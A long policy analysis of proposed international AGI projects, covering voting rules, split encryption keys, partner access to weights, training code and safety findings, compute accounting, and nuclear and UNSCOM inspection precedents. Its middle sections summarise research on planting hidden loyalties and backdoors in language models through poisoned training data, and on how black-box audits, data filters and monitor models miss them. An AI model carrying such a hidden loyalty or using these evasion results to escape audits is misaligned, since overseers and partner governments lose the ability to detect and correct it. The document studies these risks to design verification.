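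He acknowledges the drawbacks of secrecy, which he thinks helped cause Cold War scares such as the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. His remedies include a culture of internal debate, protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts. He names only American oversight bodies, but he expects public debate in every country that pays.

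### Leaks between rivals

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue for a partnership that Belfield calls "neither feasible nor desirable". They start from the danger that the losing side in an AI race might attack before the other became unbeatable. They argue that both countries would lose too much by agreeing not to build the models, which could also cure diseases and create great wealth.

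A model costs almost nothing to copy, so whichever country leads in AI could end the race at any time by sharing its model. A promise to share would not be enough, because a state could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the US and Chinese governments to put their AI investment into one laboratory that stays ahead of all others. It might merge OpenAI with DeepSeek, a leading Chinese company, under the name "OpenSeek".

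The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two states would also split inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models) roughly equally, because the best model would be of little use to a state that could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

Goldstein and Salib see no need to stop researchers from the United States and China learning from each other. Engineers at competing companies in Silicon Valley swap ideas at parties, and their employers regard this as a loss. But between the two countries, Goldstein and Salib write, "leaks are a feature", because every shared idea adds to what both can use.

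Other designers treat leaks as the main danger. Belfield would keep China out because of the risk of espionage and theft, and MAGIC's staff would vet results before sharing them even with friendly states. The disagreement is partly about which outcome would be worst. A leak between two great powers makes it less likely that one pulls far ahead of the other, but any leak makes it more likely that a dangerous method reaches someone who will misuse it.

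Goldstein and Salib do not discuss theft by outsiders, although know-how that passes freely between two large groups of researchers is easier for a third country to pick up. They also do not explain how either government would know that the other had no better laboratory at home. Leaks could make that problem worse, because researchers would go home with the joint laboratory's latest methods, which a secret project could build on. But both sides would have the same starting point, so a cheat's lead might be short.

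Letting staff discuss anything would also help with monitoring, because an engineer who suddenly refused to talk about her work would stand out. It would not help monitor the two national versions if each country adapted its own in private. American staff might then know the base model thoroughly but not know what abilities Chinese engineers had added to it. Goldstein and Salib do not specify whether each country could watch the other's adaptation work.

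### Nine founders and 52 per cent of the votes

The philosopher William MacAskill drafted a fuller set of rules in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites.

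MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but he leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both join later as ordinary members.

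Members would agree not to use more than 10^27 calculations to train a model without the project's approval, a thousand times the limit suggested for MAGIC. One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would develop the AI under contract.

Votes would depend on investment. The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that kept to the rules without joining would get 10 per cent, and new members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The most important ones, such as what values to train into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the vote.

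The two-thirds rule protects the allies less than it seems to. Companies may own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the rule counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass major decisions alone. If the rule counted all shares, the United States would need nearly 15 more percentage points, which is almost everything the other founders hold. MacAskill does not specify which shares count. In his summary, a major decision also needs two thirds of the founders to agree, which would solve the problem, but the draft treaty at the end omits this condition.

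The original Intelsat had a similar safeguard. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but for 14 kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so it also needed some European votes.

Intelsat's members also had free access to all its inventions, technical data and information, but MacAskill does not carry over this term. Under his draft treaty, the AI project owns its intellectual property, and members get a share of profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy advanced chips. He does not address whether members could read the training code or see safety findings.

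He also gives no rule on the nationality of staff. The plan describes foreign researchers as talent the United States would want, and their governments could threaten to stop them working on American AI projects if the United States refused to cooperate. Many Dutch or Korean engineers might work on the project, but probably for an American company, and the plan gives them no role as observers and no right to report to their governments. The draft treaty suggests constraints to stop the AI "from being loyal to any single country or any single person", but MacAskill does not explain how members would check this.

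The allies would rely mainly on the hardware for protection. Half the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to seize them once the project had built AGI. MacAskill does not say whether one leader could use a switch alone. In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he doubts that the United States would accept the switches and suggests a milder arrangement in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy its own.

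| Design | Who could work inside | What a partner government would get |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Vetted experts, from as many countries as possible | Benefits from results that have passed safety checks |
| Joint laboratory (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | No nationality rule in the published summary | Not specified in the published summary |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | American agencies run vetting; no rule given for allied staff | Consultation, facts about training runs, and use of the model |
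| US-China laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | Top researchers from both countries; no limits given | Its own version of the model and about half the computing to run it |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Staff of the contracted companies; no nationality rule given | Votes, profits, access to kill switches and part of the locked weights |

### Locking the weights with nine parts

MacAskill also proposes encrypting the weights, if this is technically feasible, and splitting the key among the nine founders so that any six could unlock them together. He suggests using a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing.

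Suppose the secret is the number 7, and three partners want any two of them to be able to recover it. Someone picks a second number at random, say 3, and uses the two to define a line, 7 + 3x. All the sums are modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts, so 13 becomes 2. Each partner gets the value of the line at a different point:

- A gets the value at x = 1, which is 7 + 3 = 10.
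- B gets the value at x = 2, which is 7 + 6 = 13, or 2.
- C gets the value at x = 3, which is 7 + 9 = 16, or 5.

The secret is the value at x = 0. A and B can combine their parts to find that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, or 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from A's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. A and C see a change from 10 to 5 over two steps. That is −5, or 6 modulo 11, which makes 3 per step, so they also get 7. B and C see a change of 3 in one step, and going back two steps from B's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, or 7 modulo 11.

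A's part alone reveals nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets fits A's number equally well. If the secret were 0, the line would have to rise by 10 at each step to reach A's number, and if it were 1, by 9.

To require six of nine shares, the project would replace the line with a curve that has five random numbers instead of one, and do the sums with a very large prime number instead of 11. Six points are enough to work out the curve and the secret, but with only five, every secret is still possible. Since the weights are so large, the project would probably encrypt them with a short key and split only the key.

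Under this rule, the United States would hold only one of the nine parts, despite having more than half the votes. Six allies could unlock the weights without it, while the Five Eyes countries together would be one part short. Blocking the others would take at least four founders.

The method depends on honest behaviour when the key is created and when it is rebuilt. Whoever creates the key could keep a copy before splitting it, unless the founders generate it jointly so that nobody holds the whole key. A partner could also hand in a false part when the key is rebuilt. If B gave 4 instead of 2, A and B would calculate a secret of 5, which is wrong. C could expose the error, because the false line would put C's value at 9, not 5.

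More important for monitoring, holding part of the key doesn't let a partner see the model. A German official's part would be a long random number that revealed nothing about the model's abilities, its faults or whether the Americans had given it a hidden loyalty. She could join three others in refusing to unlock the model, but would need someone else's evidence to know whether she should. The planned NATO fleet would have had both vetoes and crews of mixed nationality, who might have noticed someone bypassing the vetoes. MacAskill's plan has vetoes but no equivalent of the crews.

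Encryption also protects the weights only in storage, because ordinary chips need them unencrypted to run the model. During training the chips change the weights constantly, so the company and the data-centre operator could copy them before they were encrypted. Once six founders had decrypted the weights, the operator could keep a copy, and the founders could not take back their consent. A kill switch would stop the machines connected to it, but not a copy running elsewhere.

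Special chips might help by unlocking the weights only inside the chip and running only software the founders had approved. But the founders would then have to trust the chips' designers, who might well be American.

### Governments at the end of 2026

Some American decisions in 2026 conflicted with these plans. The June order applied to citizens of all eight countries that MacAskill proposes as co-founders with the United States. The US rule that took effect on 19 November restricted Chinese companies' access to computing power, whereas Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China share it roughly equally.

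The designers did not expect quick results. Hausenloy and colleagues left political feasibility out of their paper. Belfield thought that institutions like his might take years or decades to build, starting with an agreement on a pilot project. MacAskill wrote that many of the threats allies might use to win a place in the project were "far outside the current realm of likelihood". He wanted a plan ready in case political opinion changed suddenly, for example if leaders came to believe that AI would soon improve itself very rapidly. He has since become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

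Allies might also build without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could produce frontier models and that these countries need such a partnership to protect their sovereignty. Belfield is more doubtful. Such a group could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making with British and Canadian researchers and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could take its place.

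## What partners would need to see of weights, training code and safety findings

The least access that still allows a check is different for each kind of material. An inspector can examine a model's weights for weeks and leave with nothing worth stealing, but may be able to use the training code after an afternoon with it. Suppose again that A hosts the project, and that B and C want to know whether A is keeping its promises.

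### Weights: questions, examination and copies

Someone with the least access to a model can only query it, meaning they send it questions and read the answers. With more access, they can also examine the weights and watch what happens inside the model as it works, on machines the project controls. With the most access, they hold a copy of the model. Black-box tests rely on querying, while white-box tests look inside the model.

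If only A's citizens could access the weights, A could give the model a hidden loyalty. It could also give B and C a weaker version to query while its own ministries used a stronger one, or keep a private copy outside the project's records. Threshold sharing would not reveal any of this.

Giving partners copies of the weights creates a different problem, because the copies can leak. In January 2024 a model with 70 billion weights leaked from the French company Mistral, reportedly through an employee of a business partner that had received it. Meta's LLaMA, which the company meant to release slowly to researchers and partners, appeared on the web forum 4chan a week after its announcement. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who discuss both leaks in an opinion piece, expect companies to react by limiting outside testers to querying models. They think this would prevent leaks but ruin the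 tests, because black-box methods are shallow and unreliable, and studying a model's internal workings is almost impossible without the weights.

One proposal is to use guarded rooms like those of intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry. B's tester would hand in her phone and bags at the door. The walls would block sound and radio signals, and guards would regularly search the room for hidden devices. Inside, she could run any test she liked on the full weights, but she could not take out paper or a memory stick. She could remember her findings, but the model would be far too large to memorize. Reciting a single terabyte at 3,000 characters a minute, day and night, would take more than 600 years.

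A cheaper option than a guarded room is a laptop without working ports that only shows what is happening on the project's machines. The project could lock it remotely if the user behaved oddly, but outside the room nobody could stop the user from photographing the screen. Both options slow the work down, and Volkov and colleagues do not know whether a tester in a guarded room would be 20 per cent less productive or only a tenth as productive.

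The tester also needs to know that the model in the room is the one A uses elsewhere. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file, and changing even one weight in the model changes the hash. B's staff could calculate the hash in the room and again on the machines that serve users, and A would have to explain any difference.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to test a model without a human seeing its weights. The partners would approve a test program to run in a sealed area of a chip. Partner A would load the weights, partner B would load its test questions, and only the score would come out. A could not train the model to pass the test because A would not have seen the questions, and B could not copy the weights. Scher and Thiergart thought simple versions would be available soon,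 but doubted that existing chips could resist attacks by a well-funded state.

For everyday use, partners could query the model and keep a joint log of questions and answers. The log would let A see whether someone in B was sending millions of questions to train an imitation, and let B see whether A's staff were using the model for something the partners had not approved.

### What questioning a model can miss

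A hidden loyalty is hard to find by asking a model about it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained one into three versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each version was supposed to encourage users to act on their extreme views when doing so would help a particular politician, and to behave like an ordinary assistant with everyone else, including people whose extreme views would help a different politician.

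After training, each model showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the new test conversations meant to trigger it. It did so in at most one in 40 similar conversations without the trigger, and in at most one in 100 conversations about another politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tested the models as an auditor would, at five levels of knowledge. At the lowest level the auditor knew only that models can have hidden aims, and at the highest she knew both the politician and the trigger. They used five methods, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it, and collected 30 responses per method from each model. No method found anything until the auditor knew the politician's name, even when she knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. With the name, direct questions worked best, but they exposed the loyalty in only three to five of the 30 responses.

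The study also used Petri, which runs test conversations automatically. Without both the name and the trigger, Petri's scores for the altered models were about the same as for the originals. With both, the altered models often showed their loyalty, but the smallest unaltered model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of these audits. The auditor therefore needs an unaltered model for comparison, and B might not have one if A had trained the only version.

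An auditor could try every plausible beneficiary with every plausible trigger. With 200 beneficiaries, 100 triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 400,000 conversations, and the right trigger might not be on the list. B would have an advantage over an ordinary auditor because it would suspect A first. But the loyalty might be to one ministry or faction in A, and B would have to think of testing for that too.

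These results come from one crude kind of loyalty in models much smaller than frontier models. A loyalty that appeared more often would be easier to find, but a better-funded saboteur could probably hide one more carefully. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, but they cite earlier experiments in which researchers found some planted behaviours by measuring activity inside the model. B's tester might therefore find more by examining the model's internals in a guarded room than by querying it.

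### Training code and data

If B and C could not see the training code or data, A could use a better recipe for a model of its own, put a hidden loyalty into the shared model, or describe the start of a forbidden training run as a routine experiment. B's engineers might recognise the forbidden run if they could read the code for jobs on the shared machines.

It can take very few bad training examples to change a model. Lamerton and Roger cite research by Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 altered documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. A backdoor is a fixed response to a fixed cue, which works like a password. Lamerton and Roger planted one themselves, and it worked every time after the model had seen about 900 examples. A loyalty that depends on recognising a kind of person took much more data, about 60,000 conversations, some of which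 taught the model when to refuse.

They then mixed the altered conversations with ordinary ones to see whether this would weaken the loyalty. The model showed the loyalty in 61.5 per cent of triggering cases when one conversation in eight was altered, and in 55.5 per cent when one in 32 was. They kept the amount of altered material about the same and added more ordinary data, so the experiment does not show that fewer altered conversations would have been enough.

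Checking the data caught more than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger gave 100 random conversations from each mixture to Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, and asked it to rate how worrying each was.

| Share of conversations altered | Altered ones expected in a sample of 100 | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 8 | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| One in 16 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
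| One in 32 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

B could demand an explanation after finding one altered conversation. But the samples are tiny, and the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of the altered conversations that a random sample should contain.

Someone who expects an inspection can also disguise the training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) altered it in a way that survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Filtering failed even when the defenders knew exactly how the attackers had altered the data. Draganov and colleagues suggest adding white-box methods and audits of the finished model.

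B would therefore also need to know where the data came from. Suppose B's engineer must approve every batch before training, and one arrives from an office in A that has never supplied data before. If no one can tell her who asked for it, she might stop it even though each conversation in it looks harmless.

B could also check that A had used the data it declared. During training, the project regularly saves a snapshot of the weights. B would choose two neighbouring snapshots, rerun training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check that the result matched the later one, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. If A had secretly added data, the results should differ. But B would not detect altered data in the declared batch, because the results would still match.

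### Why the training code is the hardest to open

Only a specialist can judge whether the training code hides something, and a specialist is also most likely to understand and remember a valuable idea in it. Reviewing the code in a guarded room would not help much, because the most useful idea in a training recipe may fit in a sentence. B's reviewer could remember it without meaning to steal anything, and would find it hard to forget when she next worked on a project at home.

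Summaries do not solve the problem, because A would write them and B's reviewer would be looking for something A had chosen to hide. A summary was enough for Dr. Chen in the RAND team's example because she trusted her colleagues and only wanted to do her job.

The project could protect some know-how by separating the training data from the methods that make training more efficient. To look for a hidden loyalty, B mainly needs to read the examples that shape the model's behaviour, many of which come late in training. It has less need to know how A's engineers get more work out of each chip. The separation is imperfect, because a few lines of code can add examples during training or make some count more than others, so someone from B or C would still have to read the code that selects and handles the data.

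That might mean two or three named reviewers from each partner, who would read the code in a guarded room and agree not to join a competing project for some years. A would still be taking a risk, which it might accept from allies who had helped pay for the recipe and could fairly call it their own. If the partners were rivals, A would have more reason to refuse, and the partners might prefer to re-run parts of the training in a neutral place. This would reveal less about the code, but it could fail to detect that A had altered the data it declared.

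### Safety findings: the danger, the method and the recipe

Suppose testers discover that the project's new model can break into software that many hospitals use. Their report contains three kinds of information. The finding is that the model can do this. The method is how they discovered it, such as giving the model a copy of the software, hacking tools and several days to try. The recipe is the working attack code, which would let anyone repeat the break-in.

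B and C need the finding at once so they can help decide whether to stop the release. Their testers need the method to judge whether the result is real. The attack code is useful mainly to whoever maintains the hospital software and has to repair it. If A classed the whole report as secret because it contained that code, its partners would not get the warning.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, help to explain which parts are sensitive. They ask whether joint research would advance dangerous abilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. Their answers differ for four kinds of safety research:

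- Shared protocols, such as an agreed definition of an AI incident and rules on whom to tell, carry little risk because they mostly write down what everyone already knows.
- Research on verification, meaning ways to confirm what others claim about their AI, is also fairly suitable.
- Shared infrastructure is riskier, because a partner could misuse the computing power or tamper with the software.
- Methods for testing models are also harder to share, especially for abilities that matter to national security.

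Testing methods are sensitive partly because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, so a method that reveals a dangerous ability may also help someone use it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their models' standing instructions. A good test could also show a state trying to build a dangerous model whether it was making progress. But Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against all joint testing, since rivals could work together on tests for false or biased answers without revealing much.

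Under this reasoning, A could share its findings freely and keep some methods to itself. But B would then have to take A's word for the findings, as NASA had to when Roscosmos would not explain the hole in the Soyuz. A report that A's testers had found nothing would be even harder for B to judge, because they might not have looked hard. B's testers could still try their own methods on the same model in the guarded room, and might find a danger that A had missed or hidden, without seeing A's test.

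The partners also need to hear about dangers quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system for urgent warnings that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a warning, and the system delivered it to everyone on the list at the same time, ahead of other messages. But only the National Security Agency could send it. In a joint project, an office run by A could hold back a warning, so B and C would want warnings to reach all the governments without anyone's approval.

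Hastings-Woodhouse would also require staff to report dangerous abilities well before those abilities reach the level at which the project must pause. Early warning matters more when several governments are involved, because they would need time to argue about what the results mean.

### Sharing the lock but not the warhead

The United States set a useful precedent for sharing safety methods in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the coded nuclear weapon locks that the allies discussed for the mixed-crew fleet. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries would benefit from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

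In the 1990s the United States did not give China similar help. Locks had become more complicated, and engineers had built them deeper into the warhead, so explaining one could reveal more of the weapon's design. American scientists still worked with Chinese and Russian colleagues on guarding and monitoring nuclear material. They reduced the risk of leaks by agreeing on security rules in advance and sharing procedures and general techniques instead of designs. The exchange with China ended in 1999, the year a congressional report accused China of stealing American weapon secrets.

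Contact between the two countries has since become difficult again. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reported in 2026 that strategic competition had derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. It met Chinese experts near Beijing that July to continue unofficial talks.

A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons resembles an early lock if A can explain it without describing the model behind it. Other safeguards are harder to separate from what makes a model useful. Developers commonly train a model on people's judgements of its answers, for example, which makes it both safer and more useful. If A taught B this technique, B could also use it to build a better model.

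### Checks that answer one question

An information barrier lets an inspector check a secret object without seeing it. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, began to develop information barriers for plutonium from nuclear weapons. Inspectors needed to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium, but a full radiation measurement could reveal secrets about the weapon's design.

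The solution was to send data from detectors beside the container to a computer in a closed box, which compared them with limits the parties had agreed in advance. It could check, for example, whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium's mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether there was more than a certain amount of it. Inspectors saw only a green or red light for each check.

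Both sides had to trust the box, but the host country worried that it might secretly record the measurements, and the inspectors worried that it might always show green. They could test it on a container that should give a red light. They could also bring several identical boxes, pick one at random to use and take another apart. Engineers built prototypes, but the three-way effort ended in 2002 without putting the system into regular use.

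In an AI project, a similar device could report whether the model in the test room had the same fingerprint as the one in use, or whether a job had used the declared data. The partners would have to trust the device's makers. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival helping to develop such tools could add a backdoor and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

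An information barrier also works only if a machine can reliably check the property in question, as when a detector measures plutonium or a computer compares two fingerprints. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest there is not yet a reliable way to measure whether a model secretly favours A, so a barrier would only hide the evidence from the people who might have noticed something odd.

### Counting computing work

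Computing-based verification looks for forbidden training by accounting for what the chips do. In 90 days, 20,000 chips can supply 43.2 million chip-hours. A would keep a register of every job, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the jobs in a data centre that all the partners trusted. If the inspectors could account for all but one million chip-hours, A could not have used those chips for a forbidden run that needed ten million.

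Checking a random sample works best against large violations. Suppose inspectors re-run 300 randomly chosen jobs and always recognise a false entry. If one job in 100 has a false entry, they have about a 5 per cent chance of missing every one (0.99^300). If one in 1,000 does, the chance rises to 74 per cent. The inspectors would probably catch a big training run spread over many jobs, but could easily miss a short one that added a hidden loyalty.

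The count must also include all the chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that many data centres with about 5,000 chips each could work together on a large run, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small sites. They judged in November 2024 that most verification methods would need years of research and development. Their survey put the methods at quite different stages:

- Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none left.
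- Chips could report their approximate location by measuring how quickly they exchanged signals with known servers, but they would need better protection against tampering.
- A sealed processor attached to each chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. One version could probably be designed and tested in under two years and fitted to existing chips.
- Engineers could limit the connections between groups of 128 chips, so that each group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would need only small changes to existing technology.
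- A data centre that rivals trusted to re-run secret jobs without leaking them would be "a tall order".

The survey's forecast for the sealed processor depended on someone starting the work. The survey is now two years old, so some methods may have advanced, but a project that began in 2026 could not safely assume that all of them would be available.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes can help check many kinds of claims. Two rivals with separate projects would have to negotiate every visit. A joint project already has people from several countries in the building, so it could rely on them while the technology improved, provided that its access rules let them see enough. For B and C, enough would mean roughly the following:

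| Asset | Danger if A closes it | Danger if it leaks | Least access that still allows a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hidden loyalty, a stronger secret version or private copies | Others get a finished model | Partners' own testers examine the weights in a guarded room, compare fingerprints with the model in use and share a log of queries. Nobody gets a private copy. |
| Training data | Altered examples that change the model's behaviour | Others learn part of the recipe | Partners' reviewers read the data that shape behaviour and record where each batch came from |
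| Training code | A secret run, or software that adds a loyalty | Others can use the know-how in every later model | A few named reviewers read the code that handles data. Partners re-run parts of the training and check the register of chip use. |
| Finding that a danger exists | Partners keep using a model they would have stopped | Thieves learn which model to steal | Every partner government gets the finding at the same time |
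| Method that revealed the danger | Partners cannot judge the result | Others can draw out the same ability | Partners' testers repeat the test in the guarded room or use their own methods |
| Recipe that reproduces the danger | Nobody outside A can repair the flaw | Anyone can cause the harm | The people repairing the flaw get the recipe, and partners' testers see a demonstration |

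## Whether nationality splits stop partners from checking one another

The argument that a nationality split ruins a joint AI project's mutual monitoring has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mixed staffing lets partners check one another because their staff see the work.
2. A nationality split removes those staff from the work where cheating would matter most.
3. Nothing else reveals the cheating.
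4. So the split defeats the monitoring.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, which are all close to true for a hidden loyalty trained into the shared model. At least one premise is false for a large secret training run, because partners could detect the run by accounting for chip use even if only A's citizens could join the training team.

### Knowing as much as the operators

The first premise has an early source in nuclear policy. In 1946 a board of consultants advised the US State Department on how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the board, whose members included Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The board set out its findings in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

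The board decided unanimously that the first plan it considered could not provide security. Under that plan, nations would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Much of the work of making reactor fuel is also needed to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge an operator's intentions as well as its actions.

The board thought inspectors could detect cheating only if their agency did research of its own and was "as well and as thoroughly informed about the operations as are the operators themselves". Inspectors cannot search intelligently for a device if they have never heard of the principle behind it, and an operator who meant to cheat would hide the discoveries that made cheating possible.

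The board also doubted that enough good people would want to be inspectors. It cited an estimate that a single gaseous-diffusion plant would need 300 of them. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The board expected people to resent this, especially from foreigners. It also thought talented scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith.

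*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, do the dangerous work itself. Its staff, drawn from many countries, would mine uranium, run the production plants and research explosives. Nations would keep the safer work, under licence. The agency's inspectors would mainly have to look for dangerous work outside it, and they would recognise such work because their colleagues did it every day.

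A joint AI project would resemble this Authority. The board said that nations should have ample opportunity to learn what the Authority was doing, but it left the means for later and did not propose that employees watch one another for their governments. Its reasoning supports the claim that checking takes deep knowledge of the work, but does not show that a foreign colleague with this knowledge will notice a breach or be able to report it.

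The earlier cases give reasons to doubt that having staff inside a joint project lets a partner check on the others. Britain had staff in the F-35 office and votes on the design, but according to a British parliamentarian, the Americans changed the bomb bays without telling Britain. British scientists at Los Alamos could not have discovered what Roosevelt intended to do after the war, because their American colleagues did not know either.

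### A government that deceived its colleagues

The UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s are a more direct test, because one government reportedly ran a secret operation inside a multinational team. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM almost all its staff and paid their salaries.

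UNSCOM watched distant factories with video cameras. At first inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996 a chain of radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999), citing unnamed US officials and documents in The Washington Post, wrote that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them. The antennas could intercept the Iraqi army's communications, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons.

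According to Gellman's sources, the Americans told neither Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, nor his Australian successor, Richard Butler. The CIA did tell their American deputy, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. US officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and decided discovery was unlikely.

Several people noticed something odd:

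- Some of UNSCOM's technical staff detected short bursts of radio from the ground when American U-2 spy planes flew over, but could not find the source.
- UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who had designed the relays and who told UNSCOM little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel.
- An Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there and reported this to Tehran.
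- British intelligence intercepted the Iranian's message and in May 1997 asked the US National Security Agency to explain. Gellman's sources said that it did not.

On this account, UNSCOM's staff saw traces of the operation, much as B's engineer might see unexplained jobs on the project's chips. But they had no colleague from another country who understood the relays as well as their builders did, which is the kind of colleague the 1946 board had asked for. The colonel was well placed to ask questions, but the government he would have exposed could recall him.

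Ekeus told Gellman that the account was hard to believe, because Iraqi technicians took the relay stations apart all the time and would have found anything that didn't belong. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said it had done so to support UNSCOM. He would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known.

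### What the spying did to the inspectors' standing

The spying reports did not end the inspections, which had stopped before the first reports appeared in January 1999. Iraq had barred inspections in August 1998 and monitoring that October, and the inspectors had left in December, just before American and British air strikes. The first reports concerned a different eavesdropping operation, which UNSCOM's leaders had requested. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes how the United States gave Butler and his deputy the intercepts that were relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

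The reports did make it harder to send the same inspectors back. Arms Control Today judged that UNSCOM's credibility "may have been fatally undermined". Security Council members had already been criticising Butler, and in February he said he would not seek another term. In January the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had said through his spokesman that he had heard only rumours, but that if the charges were true they would damage disarmament work "in Iraq and elsewhere" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999). Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, after Gellman's article, Annan, Butler and Ekeus all worried that the charges would make it harder to verify later arms agreements.

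In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNSCOM had been effective in many ways. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* records that Iraq halted some banned missile projects once regular monitoring began, and resumed such work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Ekeus later told Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war that the Council had dissolved arguably the "most successful inspection regime in disarmament history" (Iraq Inquiry, *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*).

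The reforms dealt mainly with whom the inspectors worked for. Amorim (1999), in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established*, passed on a panel's advice that the UN should employ more of its inspectors directly, and that intelligence should flow only from governments to the inspectors. The United Nations (2000) planned for most UNMOVIC staff to be UN employees who could not take instructions from any government. The Mail & Guardian reported that by the time inspections resumed in 2002, the team had 270 people from 44 countries, only 27 of them American.

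UNMOVIC acknowledged that governments expect to hear whether their information was any good, and that some may have sent less because they got nothing back under these rules. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, had warned against rules this strict, arguing that inspectors often needed to share what they found, for example by asking the country that had made a machine what the machine was for.

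### What the split closes

Iraq tried to split the inspectors by nationality. On 29 October 1997 it demanded that UNSCOM's American staff leave. Butler suspended all operations on the grounds that no country had the right to dictate the nationality of the staff, according to a United Nations press briefing (1997). When three teams went out on 4 November, Iraqi officials at the sites told them they could carry on without certain members, according to a letter from Butler in the United Nations records (1997). Iraq's list of "Americans" to expel included people from Britain, Canada and Denmark, Butler told another United Nations press briefing (1997).

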